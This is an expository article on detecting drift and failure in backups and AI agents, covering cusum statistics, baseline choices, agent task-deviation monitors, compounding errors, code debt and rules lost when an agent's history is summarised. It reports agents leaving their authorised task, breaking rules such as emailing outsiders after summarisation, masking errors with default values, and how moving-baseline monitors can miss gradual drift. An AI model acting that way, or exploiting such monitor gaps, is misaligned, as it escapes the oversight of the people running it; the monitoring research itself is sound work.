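### How false alarms trade against delay

The usual choice for k is half the shift one wants to catch. If δ is that shift and σ the standard deviation, the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is after the shift than before it is

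$$\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \mu - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

A reading halfway between the old and new averages is equally probable under both, so it counts as zero. With k = δ/2, each step of the cusum therefore adds the evidence for a shift, up to a constant factor. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a small k suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, and a large k does the opposite. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that the cusum is optimal for a shift of 2k. It adds that the average delays in the standard tables are also the worst case, so no run of readings before the shift can make the average delay longer.

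Gary Lorden had already found the general trade-off in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes it as the first theory of how to minimise the worst-case delay while limiting false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

where γ is the average number of readings before a false alarm and I is the average evidence per reading after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: a detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it stops, and each reading supplies I of them.

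For the backup, I is δ²/2σ², or 0.125. The formula then gives a delay of 47 nights, which is longer than the cusum's actual delay because a false alarm every 370 nights isn't rare enough for the approximation to be accurate. It does predict changes in the delay well. Raising h from 8 to 10 standard deviations lengthens the time between false alarms from 368 nights to 1,036. The formula predicts that this adds about eight nights of delay, and in the tables the delay rises from 29 nights to 37. Reducing false alarms therefore adds relatively little delay, whereas halving the shift makes the minimum delay four times as long.

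Changes that produce strong evidence are much easier to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that once a language model starts to hallucinate, each token (a word or part of a word) provides about 3.5 units of evidence, 28 times as much as each backup provides.

An operator has to choose k and h together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies the cusum to data fed into machine-learning models, says h is commonly set to four standard deviations. With that h, k = 0.25 and both directions monitored, the backup agent would raise a false alarm about every 39 nights. All these figures assume independent readings, so false alarms will be more frequent if one slow backup tends to follow another for harmless reasons.

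Many drifts are ramps instead of jumps. Suppose the backup gets longer by b = 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.04 minutes, every night. For the first 25 nights the average deviation is smaller than k, so the total tends to fall back to zero. After that, each night tends to add more than the last. Ignoring random variation, the total reaches h on night

$$\frac{k}{b} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{b}} = 25 + 40 = 65$$

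The backup then takes 2.6 minutes longer than it used to. The cusum's advantage is smaller here than after a small jump, because the growing shift eventually triggers the fixed limit too. There is an even chance that this happens by about night 90.

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) extends Lorden's bound to changes that continue to develop. The minimum delay becomes the time the total evidence takes to reach ln γ. On a ramp, the evidence per reading grows with the square of the time since the start, so the total grows with the cube. A ramp one-eighth as steep therefore takes at least four times as long to detect, whereas a constant shift one-eighth the size takes 64 times as long. If the 80-minute limit is the only danger, an agent could report the slow ramp in a weekly summary, because on night 65 the backup is still 435 nights away from the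 limit.

### Frozen and moving baselines

The calculation depends on μ, the average that counts as normal. The agent could freeze μ after an initial period or keep recalculating it from recent readings.

With the ramp, a baseline that averages the last 30 nights lags by about 15 nights. Tonight's backup is then only 0.6 minutes above the baseline on average, less than the 1-minute allowance, so the drift never builds up in the total. After a year, the backup takes nearly 15 minutes longer, and any alarms from the cusum have been due to chance.

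A frozen baseline avoids this but also flags legitimate changes. If the company adds a table that lengthens the backup by five minutes, the cusum will raise an alarm in about a week, and again after every reset until somebody updates μ.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows both problems in simulations. Five agents asked each other questions, and the correct answers to some changed over time. Limits based on an early period gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Limits based on the last 200 rounds mostly avoided these false alarms. But once a lasting shift fills the whole window, such a monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than if there had been no shift. Helm and colleagues point out that a cusum with a moving baseline has the same weakness, and prove under simplifying assumptions that a gradual enough change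 can go entirely undetected when the baseline moves.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compares checks on single steps with a drift monitor that uses a frozen baseline. The step checks tested for forbidden tools and for chains of more than ten delegations. The drift monitor compared the agent's behaviour with its first 50 steps, using a score that combined the mix of tools, their average risk and the length of the delegation chains. The simulated agent chose among six tools. In one scenario, the share of low-risk tools fell gradually from 75% to 15% as more sensitive tools, such as writing and sending, replaced them. In another, the agent delegated work through longer and longer chains, and in a third, the mix of tools changed in a different way.

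Over 1,000 steps, the deviation score grew in all three scenarios and passed the alarm threshold of 0.20 at steps 794, 336 and 802. The step checks never fired, and could not have, because the simulated agent had no forbidden tools to choose from and its chains never exceeded five delegations. The simulation shows that large drift can consist entirely of permitted steps, but it does not measure how often real agents drift this way. It also gives no false alarm rate, because every scenario contained drift.

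Fernandez also derives a limit on the delay, roughly the threshold divided by the slope of the drift. In 300-step runs, where the same change in tools happened faster, the score passed the threshold at step 256 instead of 794.

A second monitor, with a moving baseline of 30 steps, performed less consistently. In the 300-step tool scenario, its score peaked at 0.388 on step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end, which Fernandez attributes to drifted behaviour entering the baseline. It still finished above the frozen monitor's 0.217, and it also finished higher in the third scenario, but the two scores measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which monitor is better. The decline is evidence of a weakness in the moving baseline, though it comes from a single random seed.

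A reasonable compromise is to freeze the baseline and replace it only when someone confirms that a change is legitimate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after a break is detected. The agent could also run a second monitor with a moving baseline to catch sudden changes.

Even a frozen baseline must come from a period when the agent was performing well. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three language models kept track of budgets, inventories and similar records over 100-turn conversations. Most of the decline in accuracy came within the first 20 turns, before any detector could establish what was normal. An agent's baseline should therefore come from earlier runs known to have gone well, not from the opening steps of the run being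 monitored.

### Measuring drift in an agent's behaviour

Unlike a backup, an agent's behaviour often has no obvious reading to add up. Şenol tested several measures that don't require knowing the correct answer. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has the wrong stock count can repeat it consistently, so a monitor that flags only erratic answers would miss the failure.

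Correctness is a weak signal in a single conversation, since each answer is only right or wrong. In simulations starting from 80% accuracy, Şenol's detectors reliably caught a drop in one conversation only if it was about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10, because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. A company that runs many copies of an agent could use the same approach if the copies drift together. On real conversations, pooling six conversations at a time detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both models used for validation. But each model had only two pooled stable records, and one of the four gave a false alarm.

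Other researchers measure how an agent's steps depend on what came before. *DriftGuard* (2026) looks for drift caused by an agent's stored memory. It checks whether the memory changes the next action, such as the tool or its arguments, and separately whether it changes the outcome, because a changed plan may be harmless. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) estimates how much each message shapes the next one. Swapping a message for one from another turn removed 87–92% of the measured effect, so the measure responds when the connection between messages is broken. Hafez and colleagues did not test an alarm threshold, false alarm rate or detection delay.

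The most direct test comes from He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*. Their monitor estimates whether an agent is still doing the task the user authorised. At each step, a language model fills in a structured description of what the agent did, and fixed formulas turn this into three deviation scores. They measure whether the agent has exceeded its role, left its goal or gone beyond its evidence. A weighted combination, u(t), feeds a running total:

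$$s(t) = \gamma\, s(t-1) + u(t)$$

In this formula, γ is a number below 1 that makes old deviations fade. The monitor raises an alarm if either u or s crosses its threshold, or if its rules require a strong intervention. When the deviation u is constant, the total s levels off at u/(1 − γ). If γ were 0.9, a steady deviation of 0.05 would never take the total above 0.5. A cusum, by contrast, would eventually raise an alarm for any steady deviation larger than k.

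He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 recorded runs covering desktop tasks, company filings and a clinical database. Eighty were benign. Another 81 began with the same steps as a benign run and then departed from the task at a marked point. For example, an agent might start reviewing settings unrelated to the requested fix. Because of this pairing, a monitor can't succeed just by learning that some tasks or openings are suspicious.

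When either of the two larger language models filled in the descriptions, the monitor scored above 93% in all three domains on F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. It also left at least 95.8% of benign runs unflagged, compared with 3.4% for MAS-Shield, an existing security monitor designed for a different purpose.

The test had only 80 benign runs across three domains, so a single false alarm moves a domain's result by several points. It also had as many drifting runs as benign ones. If only 1 run in 100 drifted and the monitor wrongly flagged 4.2% of the rest, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct, even if it caught every drifting run. The score counts an alarm at any step, so it doesn't measure how soon the alarm came after the drift began. The runs averaged only eight steps and the drift started at a definite point, so the test is weak evidence of how the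 monitor would handle drift that builds over hundreds of steps.

He and colleagues also tested nine measures that score one step at a time, on a separate set of runs in which agents misused legitimate tools. The best reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the three deviation scores, assigned after the whole run, reached at least 0.97. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it counted every step of a drifting run as bad, including early steps that no single-step measure could have distinguished from the matching steps of the benign run.

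The monitor did much worse on the remaining 87 runs, in which the agent appeared to stay on task but left required work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. Across the nine combinations of domain and language model, the median F1 was 18%, with a range of 0% to 98%. The best result was on desktop tasks, where completion usually changes something visible, such as a setting, and extra actions afterwards stand out. The financial and clinical tasks mostly involved reading. An agent that rereads a filing to check a figure looks much like one that rereads it for no purpose, and nothing in the environment marks the point where the task is done. He and colleagues argue that changing the alarm threshold can't fix this, and that these environments would have to record more, such as explicit completion events and the source of each piece of evidence.

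## Errors and debt that build up in an agent's own work

Disks can fill and backups can slow down without an agent's involvement, but most agents also change the things they work on, so they can cause the trouble they ought to report. An agent can make an early mistake and then build on it, or take shortcuts that make every later change harder. It can also lose an instruction when the software that runs it shortens its history. In each case, the agent's next step may look reasonable.

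### How small error rates add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the agent finishes a task of length H with probability s when

$$H \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

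An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% the figure is 693 steps, and at 98% it is only 34, so an unnoticed drop of one percentage point can halve the length of task the agent can handle.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Suppose the database agent notes at step 3 that its disk holds 2,000 gigabytes, when it holds 1,000. The agent may do all its later arithmetic correctly and still predict the wrong date for the disk filling up, and anyone who checked only step 40 would find nothing wrong.

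How long errors persist matters as much as how often they occur. Suppose an agent introduces an error on 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of finding and fixing it at each later step. The chance that its work contains an error at any given moment then settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, however long the task is. If the agent never fixes its errors, that chance reaches 63% by step 100.

An error can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The more wrong answers they planted in a model's earlier turns, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not, possibly because they didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

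When errors cluster like this, average accuracy per step is a poor predictor of whether an agent will complete the whole task without an error. Suppose the chance of a first error is 1% at each step, but after that error the agent gets half of its steps wrong. Over 100 steps, its average accuracy is 81%. If each step independently had an 81% chance of being right, the chance of a flawless run would be less than one in a billion, but the actual chance is 37%. An agent forecasting its own chance of finishing without an error needs the error rate per step from runs in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

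### How agents degrade over long runs

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how success varied with task length in 10,664 runs by nine models. The runs used four artificial tasks, each with an answer that a program could check. Three tasks gave the agent a series of up to 32 operations: updating several account balances, following one variable through a chain of assignments, and editing a short piece of text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time, so it couldn't plan its route in advance. The table shows the success rates on the fourth task.

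| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
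| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Every figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per cell, so small differences may be due to chance, but the overall decline is too large for that. Qwen2.5-72B had a perfect record at two and four steps, so testing it only at those lengths would have missed its decline.

Across all four tasks, a curve of the form pᵗ, which assumes a constant error rate, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the error rate was not constant within a run. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

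Mittal also uses an average reliability of 0.61 per step to project success rates for typical benchmarks of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100 steps. These projections don't follow from the formula, which gives only about 2% at 8 steps (0.61⁸), so the measured results are more useful.

In 21% of runs, the agent produced at least one output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. A simple counter would catch those failures. For other failures, Mittal argues that monitoring final results gives no warning because no intermediate step looks anomalous in isolation. Mittal was commenting on how companies monitor agents, and did not measure how anomalous individual steps looked. The claim is still plausible, because a wrong account balance looks like any other balance, and the single-step measures tested by He and colleagues also did poorly.

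Mittal's models were old by 2026 and several were small, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about current agents. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,000 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

Newer models still damage documents when they edit them repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of edits that cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts into one file per category and then merging the files again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%.

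Although the average score declined smoothly, about 80% of the damage came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, had at least one such drop in 38% of its runs. A method that adds up small deviations would find little before the first large drop, so an agent would do better to compare the document before and after every edit. The comparison would need to check what entries contain as well as how many there are, because the strongest models mostly left entries in place with the wrong contents. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a count would reveal.

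*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects drift over much longer periods, using 847 simulated workflows. In these projections, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how fast real agents drift.

### Debt in code that agents keep extending

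Python was the only field in which most of the models Laban and colleagues tested kept documents intact. But code can stay intact and still become harder to change. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a programmer complains that an agent kept adding if-statements to large blocks of code instead of reorganising them, even when it had written the code itself.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this habit in 15 agents. They wrote 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. The agent writes a program for the first stage, then extends its own code at each later stage without knowing what comes next. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for other languages, so an agent that assumed Python everywhere has a lot to rewrite.

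The study used two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, each function gets a mass of

$$C \times \sqrt{L}$$

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions where C is above 10. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 120. If the rest of the program is eight functions with 3 paths and 25 lines each, they also add up to 120, and erosion is 50%.

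Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The pass rate on core tests, which cover what the instructions explicitly ask for, fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, while the cost per stage more than doubled. GPT 5.5 did best but passed every test at only 14.8% of stages.

Agent code scored 0.68 on erosion and 0.44 on verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written projects. But erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so an agent that escalated whenever erosion increased would flag about half of those projects.

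Telling agents to avoid wasteful code improved the quality of their initial code but mostly did not slow its decline. For GPT 5.5, this instruction cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 but also cut the share of stages that passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Over longer periods, agents often break things that used to work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 100 stretches of real projects' histories, averaging 233 days each, and gave 20 models up to 20 rounds to make the same progress. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. For 12 of the 20 models, these breakages became more frequent in later rounds. On the tasks they solved, 15 models scored better than the human programmers on a surface style checker, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. An agent that reported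 only style warnings would therefore make its code look easier to maintain than it was.

None of this proves that poor code causes later failures, because later tasks may be harder. Two experiments controlled for task difficulty by giving agents the same task on different versions of the code.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), researchers removed functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them. An agent then attempted a follow-up task on either the rewritten code or the human original. Both versions passed the existing tests, but in 12 of 16 comparisons the follow-up succeeded less often on the agent's code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of the rewritten code's complexity did not explain the difference, but changes to input checks and error handling explained part of it.

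For instance, an agent's version might return an empty value where the human version would stop with an error. This is particularly bad for early warning because it turns a visible failure into a normal-looking result. In the failed follow-ups that Patel and colleagues examined, 86% of these changes were still in place afterwards, and an AI judge linked 21% of the failures directly to them. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) cites a large study that found a substantial share of AI-introduced issues survived into the latest versions of projects.

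*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of three tasks from 50 real projects. Agents did each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own work than when building on the developers'. The gap was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass.

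| State of the agent's code before the next task | Number of tasks | All tests pass afterwards: developers' code | All tests pass afterwards: agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier work passed its tests. When that work failed, the agent almost never repaired it and did worse on the new task. In one case, an agent split a text into lines and accidentally dropped the line endings. On the next task it read its own faulty code, copied the method and failed again.

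Patel and colleagues found that code that passes its tests can still cause problems in later tasks, but Pan and colleagues found no such effect. The difference may come partly from the follow-up tasks. Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite the very functions that the next task would change, whereas more than a quarter of Pan and colleagues' later tasks had nothing to do with the earlier ones. Three small tasks may also be too few for this kind of debt to matter. One agent fixed a compatibility problem only in the lines it was working on. Its code passed the tests for two tasks, then broke on the third, when new code needed the fix to apply to the whole file.

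### Instructions lost when the history is summarised

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software that runs an agent regularly replaces older parts of its history with a short summary. If the summary describes the current task but leaves out a standing rule, the agent carries on without the rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether seven models still followed a rule after their history was summarised. The study used nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each session stated a rule, continued with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After the history was summarised once, models broke the rule 30% of the time. In comparison sessions that never stated a rule, the rate was 47%.

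Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Some of these sessions included planted text meant to push the rule out of the summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

Summarising raised violations of company-specific rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, but by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting production data. "Warn me if the disk will fill before new storage can arrive" is also a company-specific instruction, so an agent could lose the rule that tells it to escalate. It could also lose the evidence that it should. If a summary keeps "disk at 62%" but drops last week's readings, the agent can't tell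 from it how fast the disk is filling. Chen tested neither case.

The 30% figure comes from deliberately short summaries. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. But repeated summarising increases violations, which reached 78% after four rounds, and a long-running agent may go through many rounds.

Keeping the whole history would avoid the problem, but this is impractical for long tasks. Shortening the history can also harm the work. In Mittal's experiments, success fell faster as tasks got longer when agents saw only recent history and a record of the current state. Sinha and colleagues found that shortening helped in one situation, where removing earlier turns stopped a model's old mistakes from causing new ones.

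Chen's remedy is to store the exact wording of each rule separately, put it back after every summary and check that it is still there. This reduced violations to zero in the main test and added about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted requests. The remedy works only for rules that somebody has stated explicitly. The surrounding software also has to run the check, because an agent whose summary has dropped a rule has no record that the rule existed.

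### What an agent could report about its own work

The best-supported warning sign is an earlier test that now fails. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, checking for this sign before each new task would have caught 82% of the cases that ended with a failing test, and 98% of the alarms would have been correct. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because 80% of all cases ended with a failing test and an inherited failure counts against the agent until somebody repairs it. Still, the sign is easy to check, since an agent could run the old tests after each change and report any that it broke or skipped. Pan and colleagues recommend running them, but their own agents could not because the tests were hidden.

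An agent could also measure duplicated code and erosion with ordinary software tools. The evidence that these measurements predict failure is weaker, so they probably belong in a regular summary, and the agent would escalate them only if each change is also taking more work. Places where the agent has replaced an error with a default value seem more worth reporting, given the results of Patel and colleagues. The agent can easily count unreadable tool calls and repeated attempts from its own log. Mittal found that unreadable tool calls increase with length, but none of these studies measured whether a growing number of retries or unresolved warnings predicts failure.

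They also do not test whether agents can track such figures and report them in time. For example, Orlanski and colleagues withheld the quality scores from their agents. For now, people do most of the checking. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of surveyed developers said they always or often verify AI-written code before using it. Of the 20 developers interviewed, 14 tested the code and nine checked it with another AI tool, but only five inspected the changes to the project as a whole.

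## Learning to forecast failure from past outcomes

Engineers chose most of the warning signs described so far, such as a slower recovery or a test that no longer passes. A monitor could instead learn the signs from records of past runs. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 runs of its database agent, 100 of which failed. The logs contain every step and the final outcome, but not the moment when each failed run started to go wrong. The monitor has to forecast the outcome at every step, but it has only one label per run to learn from.

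People or language models could review failed runs and mark where each went wrong, but this is expensive and the marks may not be much use. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each point. They then asked four leading language models where the runs had gone wrong. At 66% of the steps the models marked, the chance of success did not drop, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Some marked mistakes may have been repairable, and others may have come after the run was already lost. Many monitors therefore learn from outcomes alone.

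### Copying the outcome to every step

The simplest method cuts each past run into prefixes and labels each prefix 1 if the run eventually failed and 0 if it succeeded. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the prefix. If 200 runs share a prefix and 30 of them fail, the classifier gets the best training score by giving that prefix a 15% risk of failure.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this method labels many normal actions as failures. That is a serious flaw if the monitor is supposed to find the moment when something went wrong. But the labels are correct targets for a forecast, since 15% of these runs did fail. Each label carries little information, so the method needs many runs. With 20 runs instead of 200, the observed failure rate could easily be 5% or 25%.

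*PrefixGuard* labels a prefix (the steps of a run so far) as positive only if the run ends in failure within H more steps. A program turns each step into a structured record of the action, the tool and the result, and a small neural network updates its risk estimate after each record. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Longer horizons gave earlier alarms but sometimes lower recall, because they label more prefixes as positive while the failure is still far off. Older methods for monitoring logs and business processes gave alarms just before the run ended.

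A monitor can also wait until it is confident. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a predictor on runs cut off at random points, and let it make a prediction only when its probability of success or failure passed 90%. On two benchmarks of tool-using agents, it made early predictions on 45% and 37% of runs, and 84% and 90% of those predictions were correct. The 84% suggests some overconfidence, because a calibrated predictor would be right at least 90% of the time at that threshold. These figures combine predicted successes and failures, so they don't show how well it predicts failures.

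A more basic problem is that a classifier can predict outcomes well without learning anything about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1, and every run of the second a risk of 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

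In large collections of agent runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind a typical AUROC are between runs of different tasks or by different models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. Scores improved later in the run and were higher for weaker agents. In replays with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only once this within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

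Knowing that a task is hard is still useful because an agent could escalate before starting, which gives the longest possible lead time. But the database agent does the same job every day, so it needs to know what is different this month.

### Modelling the time to failure

The final outcome leaves out how long the failure took to arrive. A time-to-failure model uses this information. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance of failing at step t for a run that has survived until then:

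$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

Here T is the step at which the failure happens. The input for each training example is what the monitor knew at one step, and the target is whether the failure happened at that step. The chance of failure within the next H steps is then

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{H}\big(1 - h(t+k)\big)$$

The main advantage is that unfinished histories remain useful. Suppose a company starts with 100 servers. Ten fail in the first month, and at the end of that month the company retires 40 others for reasons unrelated to their condition. Of the 50 still running, ten fail in the second month. Counting the retired servers as successes gives a two-month failure rate of 20%, and leaving them out gives 33%. The correct rate comes from each month's hazard, which is the share of servers running at the start of the month that fail during it. The hazards are 10% and 20%, so the chance of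 surviving both months is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the failure rate is 28%. Statisticians call the retired servers censored, meaning that they are known to have survived at least a month but their failure times are unknown.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a model of this kind to language-model agents. The event is an agent's first claim, which ends the episode, and agents that make no claim in 20 steps are treated as censored. The model has a separate term for each step, to capture the effect of elapsed time, and further terms for the experimental conditions. The study uses it to compare agents and conditions, not to give live warnings. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a live version, with inputs such as the consistency of an agent's answers and the trend in its response time, but its survival curves are hypothetical.

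These models need a meaningful failure time, such as the moment a disk fills up. A coding run that fails its final tests has no obvious failure time, and using the end of the run may teach the model only how long runs last. The reason for censoring also matters, because if engineers replace the disks that look most dangerous, the censored cases are the ones most likely to have failed, and the model will underestimate the hazard. A successful warning system causes the same problem by preventing the failures it would learn from. Forecasting many steps ahead also requires an assumption about how the inputs will change.

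### Finding the telling steps

Multiple-instance learning treats a whole run as one labelled "bag" and its steps as unlabelled "instances." In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. The input at each step is again everything up to that step, but the training target applies only to the whole run.

Aviation researchers developed much of this approach to find precursors in flight recordings. *Discovery of Precursors to Adverse Events using Time Series Data* (Janakiraman, Matthews and Oza, 2016) introduced an algorithm called ADOPT. It treats normal flights as examples of an expert avoiding the adverse event, and uses them to infer a value for each state of the aircraft. It then compares the best state the aircraft could have reached next with the one it did reach, and marks a large loss of value as a possible precursor. The researchers used it to study go-arounds,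 in which pilots break off a landing. ADOPT did not yet use multiple-instance learning.

A precursor to a bad flight can also occur in a normal flight if the crew then corrects it. Methods that look for patterns found only in bad flights would discard such a precursor. Any precursor search faces this difficulty, and ADOPT was designed to address it.

Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, switched to whole-flight labels. The data included about 500 flights that were too fast at the 1,000-foot checkpoint before landing. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier readings, gave a risk at each quarter of a nautical mile over the last 25 miles. The highest of these risks became the prediction for the flight:

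$$\hat{y} = \max(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_L)$$

Training pushes the maximum risk towards 0 for a normal flight, so every step must have a low risk. For a flight with an incident, at least one step must have a high risk, which the network can assign to any step.

Janakiraman removed airspeed from the inputs so that the network could not infer the outcome directly from it. The network still reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new flights, compared with 0.94 for a version without memory. ADOPT scored 0.83, although it was not built to classify whole flights. The network flagged late extension of the flaps, the wing surfaces that help slow the aircraft. One mile before the checkpoint, 85% of normal flights had their flaps at the final setting, compared with 12% of the fast ones. Late flaps may be partly a symptom, because crews may delay extending them when the aircraft is already too fast.

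The false alarms show a weakness of the maximum rule. On one flight, a speed setting was too high about ten miles out, and the crew later corrected it. The network detected this real precursor, but the flight counted as a false alarm because it ended normally. Training on such flights makes a network less likely to flag precursors that crews usually fix. On another flight, the crew extended the flaps late but the speed was normal throughout, so the network's alarm was wrong. *Multi-Class Multiple Instance Learning for Predicting Precursors to Aviation Safety Events* (2021) later extended the method to several kinds of event.

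### Telling turns in conversations and agent runs

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, applied multiple-instance learning to conversations and language-model agents. They first measured how much of a failed run is informative. Three language models read 100 failed runs from each of five datasets and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Between 5% and 11% of turns had an average rating of 4 or more, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. A person who rated 50 of the runs found a similar pattern.

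The monitor has several parts, all trained on final outcomes. At each turn, a fixed language model converts the recent history into a list of numbers. One network uses these numbers to predict the outcome directly, as described earlier for labelled prefixes. Baidya and colleagues call this the naive prediction, b.

Two other networks look for telling turns. One gives turn k a risk score, s, and the other gives it an attention weight, π. The weights for a run add up to 1, and the prediction for the whole run is the weighted sum

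$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_k s_k$$

Suppose a run has three turns with risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The prediction is the weighted sum, about 0.83, and almost all of it comes from the last turn. If the run failed, training reinforces that weighting. Unlike the maximum rule, this sum can spread the weight over several turns.

A live monitor can't calculate these weights, because each depends on every turn in the run, including later ones. Baidya and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a turn's final weight from the history so far, a step called distillation. The monitor multiplies this estimate by the turn's risk score to get the turn's contribution, and keeps the ten largest contributions so far. A final network combines these with the naive prediction and the elapsed time to produce one probability of failure.

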